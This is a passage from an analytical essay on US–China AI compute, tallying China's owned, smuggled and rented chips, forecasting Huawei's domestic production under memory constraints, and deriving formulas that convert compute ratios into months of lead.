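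Epoch AI's median is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, for two reasons that matter about equally. Epoch AI counts more chips, 466,000 compared with 378,000, and assumes that more of them were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The Financial Times had reported that the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after model on the Chinese market, which supports that assumption.

Trade statistics give some independent support to the claim that large quantities of chips moved through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, at the same price as the Supermicro servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Two countries' customs records often disagree for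 innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port or being classified differently. But 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began requiring export permits, which differences in record-keeping are unlikely to explain. These chips can't be added to Epoch AI's total, since they may include the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips.

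### Rented chips

Analysts have the least evidence about the compute China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post in the newsletter The Substrate, estimated a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million.

The lower bound adds up the rental deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, Cassia King started with the 20 million H100e that leading American designers had sold since 2022. She removed chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left about 16 million, and then chips that cloud companies set aside for America's leading AI laboratories, which left about 11 million. After accounting for Epoch AI's remaining category of unnamed buyers, she arrived at 9 million H100e available to rent.

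That figure measures the market, and Chinese firms could reach it only by outbidding every other customer in the world. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. Her lower bound may also be too high, because companies sometimes abandon reported deals. In early November, for instance, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, according to ChinaTalk.

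ChinaTalk's April figure of 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, also starts from known projects, above all a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, southern Malaysia. Zakaria then multiplied the total by a factor to account for undiscovered deals. Evidence published since suggests that his median was too high for the time. In November, ChinaTalk counted about 0.7 million H100e added between January and October at sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and nearby Batam, Indonesia. If the rented pool in large clusters reached 1.2 million after that growth, it was around half a million at the start of the year. Smaller clusters would add to both numbers.

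The delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres hardly affects training, which depends on the speed of the connections between chips in the same cluster. Engineers only have to deliver the data at the start and collect the model at the end. 80,000 Hours describes a Chinese team that did this in 2025 by flying to Malaysia with its training data on hard drives. Zakaria also doubted that rented chips were useful for training, because he thought the delay would rule out large runs. By November ChinaTalk had changed its view and treated the rented clusters as some of the best training compute China has.

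### Errors that move the answer

A country's stock is all the chips it has on a given date, and its flow is the number it adds in a year. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an IFP forecast for 2026 of 6.89 million B300-equivalents from the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. Both comparisons are of flows of newly made chips, and neither includes the American chips that China buys, smuggles or rents. Treating the 50-fold ratio as a ratio of stocks would therefore greatly overstate the American advantage. Stock counts can be too high if they include chips that no longer work. ChinaTalk's tally, for example, includes every chip sold since 2020, with no deduction for those that have burnt out.

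**Ownership and access.** King writes that China will own less than 5 per cent as much compute as the United States in 2026, a figure that leaves out rented chips. Analysts who add rented chips to China's total should also subtract them from the American total. Suppose American cloud companies own 16 million H100e and Chinese firms own 1.8 million, a ratio of about nine to one. If Chinese firms rent 1 million of the American chips, the Americans have 15 million left to use and the Chinese have 2.8 million, a ratio of just over five to one. Counting rented chips also makes smuggled chips a smaller share of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100e make up roughly a third of that compute, but its total excludes rented chips. Including a million of those would lower the share to below a quarter.

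**Double counting.** An analyst could count Megaspeed's chips twice, as well as the Ascend processors that TSMC made. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres, so Epoch AI counts about 111,000 H100e as possibly smuggled. If some of the missing chips were in other data centres outside China and served Chinese customers, a count of rented compute might already include them.

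ChinaTalk counted CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). But CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, each equivalent to less than a third of an H100. By Epoch AI's conversion, CNAS's estimate was 103,000 H100e.

**4-bit and 8-bit speed.** A Blackwell chip does about twice as many operations per second in 4-bit format (FP4) as in 8-bit format (FP8), while the H100 gains nothing from the smaller format. Four hundred thousand B200s therefore equal about 1 million H100e in FP8 and about 2 million in FP4. American companies hold far more Blackwells than Chinese ones do, so counting in FP4 widens the American lead. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, depending on the format. Developers use FP4 mainly to serve models, so FP8 is the better unit for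 a question about training.

Counting chips by peak speed badly undervalues the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. Nearly 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100 equivalents to ChinaTalk's total. Nvidia rated the H20's memory bandwidth at 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100, so a count by bandwidth would make the same chips worth about 1.8 million H100s. The lower figure is more useful for training new models, and the higher one is closer for serving finished models. China could therefore have enough compute to serve models but not enough to train them.

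Reports describe IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 in different ways. ServerNews and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a summary on a market-news site, describe it as the American advantage in compute for training. 80,000 Hours says that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, without limiting the figure to training.

The broader version can't be right. A ratio of sixteen to one would require about 74 million H100e, sixteen times IFP's own figure of 4.6 million for China. Leading designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and the IFP forecast that Feith quotes adds about 24 million in 2026, even at the higher of the two B300 conversion rates. If all 44 million were in American hands, the ratio would still be less than ten to one, so Parrack's nine to one is about as high as a ratio of total stocks can go on these numbers.

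The ratio of 16 can still be correct for leading laboratories, because a few companies hold a larger share of the country's chips in the United States than in China. Other totals give lower ratios. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for instance, attributes 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset to the United States and 15 per cent to China, a ratio of five to one. The dataset covers only the clusters its researchers could identify in early 2025, so it probably misses many Chinese ones.

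### A ledger of Chinese compute

The table gives chip counts in millions of H100e, at 8-bit speed. The first six rows are for the end of 2025, or as close to it as the sources allow. The smuggling row uses Epoch AI's values because Epoch documented its cases more fully than ChinaTalk did.

| Source of compute | Low | Middle | High | Whose values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | ChinaTalk, April |
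| Chinese-made chips | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | ChinaTalk, April |
| Smuggled chips | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Total owned | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Sum of the rows above |
| Rented abroad | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | ChinaTalk, April |
| Total accessible, end of 2025 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.1 | Owned plus rented |
| Total accessible, late 2026 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 6 | See below |

The totals come from unrounded figures. The range for 2025 is too wide because it sums the low ends and the high ends separately, as in ChinaTalk's tally. If the errors are independent, a 90 per cent range would be roughly 2.4 to 4.3 million.

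The three values for late 2026 come from separate sources, so they don't form a statistical range. The low value adds IFP's 1 million rented H100e to the forecast from IDC and Inspur, the middle value is IFP's total, and the high value is the total that ChinaTalk's November model implies. Huawei's production this year, which Epoch AI expects to be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, changes each value only slightly.

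## Forecasting how many AI chips China will make itself

Chinese-made chips supplied about 0.9 million of the 3.1 million H100e of compute in the ledger for the end of 2025. They will matter more in later years. The US government can tighten its rules on exports, smuggling and rentals, but it can only slow production inside China, so the lead from those rules lasts until Chinese factories fill the gap. The rules may also change how fast those factories grow.

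### What limits production

Chipmakers print many copies of a processor, called dies, on a silicon wafer and then cut them apart. The share of dies that work is the yield. A packaging company joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make finished chips. Whichever is scarcer, dies or memory, limits output, so a forecaster has to estimate how many chips the supply of each allows, then multiply the smaller number by the speed of one chip to get total computing power.

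SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's newest Ascend chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that SMIC's most advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan) cites a later CNAS estimate of 26 per cent for SMIC.

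Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect that ruins them. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70 per cent yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would have a 12 per cent yield on an 800-square-millimetre die. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 per cent at 665 square millimetres, the size of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent at 400, roughly the size of those in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. A 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C, but SMIC can get more of them from the same wafers.

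Even at poor yields, wafers don't look like the tightest limit on production. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which 36 work if the yield is 26 per cent. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, with two dies in each. If packaging ruins a fifth of the dies, SMIC has to process about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of its estimated capacity. Phone chips compete for the same lines. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that China makes more than 50 million of them a year. At a 70 per cent yield, they would take another 13,000 wafers a month. Wafer supply would limit Huawei's output only if SMIC's real capacity were around a third of the estimate.

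The speed of each chip is a longer-lasting problem. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Ascend 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit speed, and Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects that gap to reach 17.5 times next year. Immature software slows Huawei's chips further. DeepSeek's engineers found that a 910C did about 60 per cent of an H100's work, although its specifications imply 76 per cent. DeepSeek also couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on hand.

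Memory is scarcer than wafers. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between when America announced its ban in December 2024 and when it began enforcing it. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Huawei must then rely on smugglers, on slower types of memory, or on Chinese HBM from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, and a smaller firm, XMC. According to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, the three foreign suppliers were more than two generations ahead of CXMT in late 2025.

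### Working through Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI based its 2026 forecast on the memory available for each type of chip. Multiplying its chip counts by each chip's speed gives the last column.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
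| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 867,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e, close to the sum here. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's total is 3.8 per cent of that, which is the source of the claim that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each is about 15 per cent as fast as the average Nvidia chip.

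Chinese HBM accounts for only 121,000 of those H100e, or 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but they only delay the output.

Epoch AI's figure of around 1 per cent for 2028 counts only chips with Chinese HBM, of which Huawei would make about 1 million H100e, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million H100e. Epoch AI's website summarises this as the share without foreign memory, but the calculation also leaves out chips like the 950PR, whose slower memory can be Chinese. Such chips are half of those Huawei is making this year. If Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, each as fast as an H100, its share would rise to nearly 2 per cent.

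Epoch AI expects memory to matter less and chip speed more by 2028. It forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte will grow from 2.7 times to 9. The overall gap, which is the product of the two, would narrow only from about 200 times to about 100. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China raises its HBM wafer production eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

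### Why the forecasts differ

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached similar percentages by a simpler method. McGuire, who favours the controls and worked on them in government, assumed a number of chips for each company and multiplied it by the speeds on that company's published roadmap. In his generous case, Huawei falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. In his median case, it reaches 1 per cent.

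| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2026 | Huawei's share in 2026 | Compared with | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | Under 4% | Nvidia | Not given |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | About 0.5% | Nvidia | About 1% in 2028 |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million | 4% | Nvidia | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% | Nvidia | 1% in 2027 |
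| IFP, as Feith quotes it | Not given | 1 to 2% | American production | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | About 1% | Nvidia | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, memory for every die | Over 5 million | About 17% | Nvidia | Not given |

Patel and colleagues did not calculate the two shares given for them, which come from multiplying their chip counts by the 910C's speed and dividing by Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. IFP's share is its forecast for Huawei divided by its forecast for the United States, both in B300-equivalents. IFP's share is lower partly because the American forecast includes chips from companies other than Nvidia.

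McGuire and Epoch AI agree less than their similar percentages suggest. McGuire's generous case has Huawei making about 1.3 million H100e in 2026, 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate, but he also expects Nvidia to make more, so Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's is nearly the same in both forecasts. His generous figure for 2025, 800,000 chips, is the number SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider likely, while the US government's figure was 200,000. Forecasts for 2028 deserve caution when estimates for 2025 differed fourfold near the end of that year.

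Part of the confusion comes from misquotation. McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of an HBM shortage. But SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips and estimated that Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026. McGuire seems to have dated the shortage a year too early.

Patel and colleagues agree with Epoch AI about Chinese HBM. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM, because they thought the stockpile would be gone and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei did use the slower memory, in a chip for the early stage of answering a query, when memory speed matters less.

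SemiAnalysis's estimate of 5 million chips shows how much depends on the memory ban. At the 910C's speed, that would be 3.8 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's forecast for 2026. SemiAnalysis argues for strict enforcement of the ban, and its estimate assumes that SMIC, Huawei's packagers and Huawei's customers could all handle the extra chips. But if the estimate is even half right, HBM smuggling deserves as much attention as the smuggling of finished chips. Epoch AI found that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, an implausibly large amount, its output would reach 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

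### The evidence from late 2026

Chinese HBM is arriving late. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent samples of HBM3 to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. Some reports at the time put CXMT's yield close to Samsung's. A year later *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, said that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's newer HBM3E was usable, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. CXMT still planned limited production before the end of the year because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory. In late November *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, judged that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

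Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks too high for 2026. Removing all of them would lower Huawei's compute only from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's, so the delay matters more for the 2027 and 2028 forecasts. At a yield of 70 per cent, CXMT would get nearly three times as many usable stacks from the same wafers as it does at 25 per cent. A lack of money shouldn't hold the company back, since it made a profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

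It is unclear who makes Huawei's current memory. Huawei markets the memory in the 950PR as HBM under its own brand and doesn't name the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware follows Huawei in calling it HBM, but Epoch AI infers from its low bandwidth and a purported photograph of the chip that it is a cheaper type. If Huawei has a hidden supplier of real HBM, the forecasts based on CXMT and XMC are too low.

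In September Huawei moved up the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 before the end of 2027. If Huawei delivers, the 960DT will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory bandwidth.

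A faster chip does not necessarily mean more total compute, though. The 960DT has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT, but it uses 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the larger version of the 950DT and three times as much as the smaller one. As long as memory limits production, each gigabyte therefore yields the same 8-bit compute in a 960DT as in the larger 950DT, and a third less than in the smaller one. On Huawei's roadmap, compute per gigabyte does not improve until the Ascend 970 in 2028. Huawei also doubled the planned 4-bit speed of another version, the 960PR, which would raise total compute measured in 4-bit arithmetic but not in 8-bit.

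Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips for the domestic market. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre, half of all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing has drafted a plan to spend $295 billion on a national network of data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that factories can supply them by the projected date of 2028.

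### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia's chief executive put its share at about half in May 2025, and a year later he said the company had largely conceded the market. Chinese laboratories that would have stayed with Nvidia now have a reason to work with Huawei. Epoch AI describes how heavier use could expose faults in Huawei's software, and how fixing these could lead more developers to adopt its chips, which would expose further faults to fix.

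Some of the spending fits this account. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion worth in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. After the November rule on rented chips, Hindustan Times reported that Alibaba would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency. Its 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weakness, five years before the first chip rule, and large state investments followed. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, described China as aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Beijing has also in effect kept out the H200s that Washington now allows, to encourage use of domestic chips. This evidence shows what Beijing wanted, but not that Chinese companies would have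 moved toward self-sufficiency as quickly if they could still have bought Nvidia's best chips.

A stronger reply, from the Institute for Progress, is that American chips would add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's, because even Huawei's peak output would fall well short of Chinese demand. Huawei would sell every Ascend it could make with or without the controls, so extra customers can't raise its output while memory is short. They can raise its prices and profits, which pay for future factories, and help it improve its software, so any acceleration would show up years later. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent, although Reuters links the increases to the cost of memory.

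Investment dates offer one test of the two accounts. XMC began building its HBM line in February 2024, and CXMT was developing HBM3E as early as that year, so both projects seem to have started before the United States banned HBM exports in December 2024. But the American press had discussed a ban for months, and both companies were already serving chip designers that had lost access to Nvidia's best products. The dates therefore can't rule out that the companies were responding to the expected ban or to earlier controls.

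Comparing products made by the same company is more informative. CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest supplier of ordinary memory, with about a tenth of global revenue. In HBM, where China most urgently needs to replace foreign supplies, it trails the leaders by at least a generation and discards most of what it makes. HBM is harder to make, which explains some of the difference, but the remaining gap suggests that bans on equipment slow Chinese companies more than demand speeds them up.

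A clean test of whether export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking would need a period when Chinese firms could freely buy good American chips. If Huawei's orders, prices and investment then fell, that would strongly support the acceleration argument. The approval of H200 sales could have provided this test if Beijing had let the chips in. Data on Chinese equipment purchases before and after each rule would also help, if analysts separated stockpiling from purchases for expansion. On present evidence, acceleration probably adds little to output before 2028, while HBM limits production. Its effect after that could be large, but nobody has measured it.

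### Entering home production in the account

Acceleration can be modeled as a shift in time. Suppose the controls block 3 million H100e of foreign chips a year and bring Chinese production forward by one year. Both numbers are invented. With the controls, the table assumes that China makes 1 million H100e in 2027 and 2028, in line with Epoch AI's forecast, and 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch's optimistic scenario. The 2029 value is interpolated. Without the controls, production in each year equals the previous year's figure with them. The table's figures are in millions of H100e.

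| Year | Home output with controls | Home output without | Extra home output | Foreign chips blocked | Compute denied that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2028 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2029 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2030 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 3 | −8 | −2 |

The controls have their full effect for two years, add nothing in 2029, and by the end of 2030 leave China with slightly more compute than it would have had without them. If they bring Chinese production forward by only six months, the running total in 2030 is still about 3 million in America's favour, and if they don't bring it forward at all, it is 12 million. The result depends almost entirely on how steeply Chinese output rises after 2028 and how much of that rise the controls cause.

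Three caveats weaken this result. Reaching 15 million would require more memory factories than most forecasters expect. The same number of chips also matters less each year as American output grows. The 2 million H100e that China gains by 2030 is about a week of the production Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, while the 6 million it loses by the end of 2028 comes when its own factories make only 1 million a year. Finally, the table covers only rules on finished chips. Controls on machinery and memory have the opposite effect, because they lower the 15 million itself, so they need to be counted separately.

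## Converting a compute ratio into months

Converting a compute ratio into months requires a growth rate, and the choice of rate often changes the answer more than the chip count does. A country with a sixteenth of another's compute would be one year behind if both multiplied their compute by 16 every year, but four years behind if both doubled it every year.

### The lead formula

The growth rate has to include gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. Analysts combine the two into effective compute, a laboratory's computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A training method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles a laboratory's effective compute with the same chips.

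Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both sides multiply theirs by G every year.

1. A year ago the leader had 1/G of its present effective compute. Two years ago it had 1/G², and t years ago it had 1/G^t.
2. The follower now has 1/R of what the leader has now.
3. The follower is therefore where the leader was t years ago, where G^t = R.
4. Taking logarithms gives t = ln R / ln G in years, or 12 × ln R / ln G in months.

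A leader with 100 times the follower's effective compute, when both grow tenfold a year, is two years ahead.

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Raising it from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much time as raising it from 16:1 to 32:1. Small changes in the ratio therefore have little effect on the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of a training run, which would cut a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that would shorten the lead by less than three days. ChinaTalk argues that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than people expect. At 15-fold growth, giving up half would shorten it by about three months.

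The table applies the formula to a ratio of 16 to 1. The months are arithmetic, not published estimates.

| Compute growth a year | Algorithm growth a year | Combined growth (G) | Months behind at 16 to 1 | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Not counted | 5-fold | 20.7 | 5.2 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 5-fold | 16-fold (catch-up) | 80-fold | 7.6 | 1.9 |

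The fivefold rate is the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold, the first row becomes exactly 24 months. Much of the growth in compute comes from using more chips. RAND describes training runs going from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. Faster chips and longer runs account for the rest.

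Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly reduction of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the sixfold row is a little beyond the fast end. The estimate used models up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, which is one reason to consider faster rates.

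The 16-fold row instead describes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a result falls once somebody else has achieved it. A follower can copy proven methods and skip the failed ones, so its compute needs fall faster than the leader's. In Epoch AI's example, DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, while OpenAI's o1, which R1 followed within months, took perhaps 4 × 10^25. But Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a speculative guess, and one pair of models can't establish an annual rate, so the 16-fold rate is an assumption about how fast catching up might be. It also covers gains from distillation, so subtracting distillation again from the 7.6 months would count it twice.

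Miscounting China's chips by a factor of two causes an error of about three months at 15-fold annual growth. Leaving out algorithmic progress adds more than eight months.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that American and Chinese compute grow at the same rate, which keeps the ratio between them constant. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much so far. Spending projections also support the assumption. Heffernan cites projections that the largest American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, with both totals growing by roughly 80 per cent. However, Epoch AI expects the gap may widen in the next few years because American companies are building much larger data centres.

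If the leader and follower grow at different rates, a single number of months can't describe the gap. The backward-looking gap that scaling01 uses depends on the leader's growth, and the forward-looking gap depends on the follower's. The IFP forecast that ServerNews reports implies that China's total compute will grow 1.9-fold in a year. With algorithms improving threefold, China's effective compute would grow about 5.7-fold. At that rate, a Chinese developer would need 19 months to close a 16-fold gap, even if the American lead measured backwards was only 12 months.

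Nineteen months is probably too long for a leading laboratory, which can put a rising share of its chips into its biggest training run, as American developers have done for years. The stock of American-designed chips will roughly double in 2026, while the largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year. The growth rate therefore has to measure the same thing as the ratio. Parrack's ratio of nine to one compares whole countries. If each country's chip stock grows 2.2-fold a year, nine to one is a lead of 33 months in chips, which supports his phrase "multiyear lead". With threefold algorithmic progress a year added, the lead falls to about 14 months of effective compute.

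**Shared algorithms.** Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out the theory behind this assumption in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They argue that better algorithms and cheaper chips let more developers reach any given level of performance (the access effect) and let the developers with the most compute reach higher levels (the performance effect). Capabilities therefore spread, but the biggest investors still tend to get each new one first. In the formula, shared algorithms shorten the delay by raising G and leave R unchanged. Epoch AI similarly says that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick.

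In practice, followers learn of new methods late. If Chinese laboratories get each improvement s months after American ones, the delay grows by s × ln a / ln G, where a is the yearly improvement in algorithms and G is overall yearly growth. If algorithms improve threefold a year and overall growth is 15-fold, a six-month lag adds 2.4 months, so a 16-fold compute ratio gives nearly 15 months instead of 12. A lag of six months is plausible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Some methods, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so the leader gains more from them even after everyone knows them.

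Copying lowers the effective compute ratio. Besides finding more chips, which reduces R itself, Chinese developers have turned to industrial espionage and distillation, according to CNAS (2026). Both let a follower get more from the chips it has, so an analyst can account for them by dividing R by the size of that gain. If distillation doubles the value of China's chips, a ratio of 16 becomes 8.

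The 12-month delay assumes that both laboratories use the same share of their compute for final training runs, but a laboratory short of chips can use a larger share. If the leader uses 20 per cent and the follower 40 per cent, a 16-to-1 gap in total compute becomes an 8-to-1 gap between the runs, and the delay at 15-fold annual growth falls from 12 months to 9. The follower then runs fewer experiments and has less capacity to serve users.

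### IFP's 13 months

IFP used a different method to convert the 16-to-1 ratio into a lead of about 13 months, before accounting for distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP relied on how capabilities have historically scaled with compute. Heffernan identifies the measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

To convert a compute ratio into time through the index, an analyst can estimate from past models how many points a model gains when its compute doubles. Multiplying that gain by the number of doublings in the ratio, which is four for a ratio of 16, gives the gap in points. Dividing the gap by the number of points the best American model gains in a year gives the time in years.

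Epoch AI puts the recent pace at about 15 points a year. At that pace, IFP's 13-month lead equals about 16 points, which implies about four points for each doubling of compute. That figure is inferred from IFP's result, because the press accounts don't report the one IFP used. Estimates of it can easily be too high, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, and a simple comparison attributes both gains to compute. If compute alone were worth three points per doubling, the lead would fall to under 10 months.

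The conversion depends just as much on how fast the index rises. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. At the earlier pace of roughly 8 points a year, a 16-point gap would have equalled two years of progress. The acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which may also have changed how many points a doubling of compute adds, so an analyst can't assume the old relationship still holds. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a new statistical model, according to a November 2026 entry in its *Our latest work*, so repeating IFP's calculation might give a slightly different figure.

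Even so, the two routes agree closely. Thirteen months for a 16-fold ratio implies that effective compute grows 13-fold a year (fivefold from chips multiplied by 2.6-fold from algorithms), which is close to the second row of the table. The agreement is only modest support, because both routes use Epoch AI's data on much the same models.

IFP estimates that distillation closes half the gap, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two are equivalent because the lead in months is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio. Four is the square root of 16, so a fourfold gain halves the lead from a 16-fold ratio, whatever the growth rate. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI has measured.

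Astral Codex Ten uses a more generous rule of thumb, in which a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, compared with about 11 months under IFP's conversion. This rule implies that effective compute grows 3.2-fold to tenfold a year, and it would make a 16-fold ratio worth 14 to 29 months. The 29-month figure holds only if effective compute grows more slowly than Epoch AI's estimate for training compute alone.

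### The delay formula

A compute ratio describes the whole lead. To find what one rule adds, an analyst needs to know how much later the restricted country reaches a given amount of compute because of that rule. Suppose the rule removes a share f of the compute the country would otherwise have, and the country's compute grows h-fold a year.

1. Without the rule, the country would have C units today. With it, the country has (1 − f) × C.
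2. After t years of growth, it has (1 − f) × C × h^t.
3. It is back to C when h^t = 1/(1 − f).
4. The compute delay is therefore 12 × ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln h months.

Here f has to be the net loss. If a rule cuts off 30 per cent of a country's compute and buyers replace a third of the loss from other sources, f is 20 per cent.

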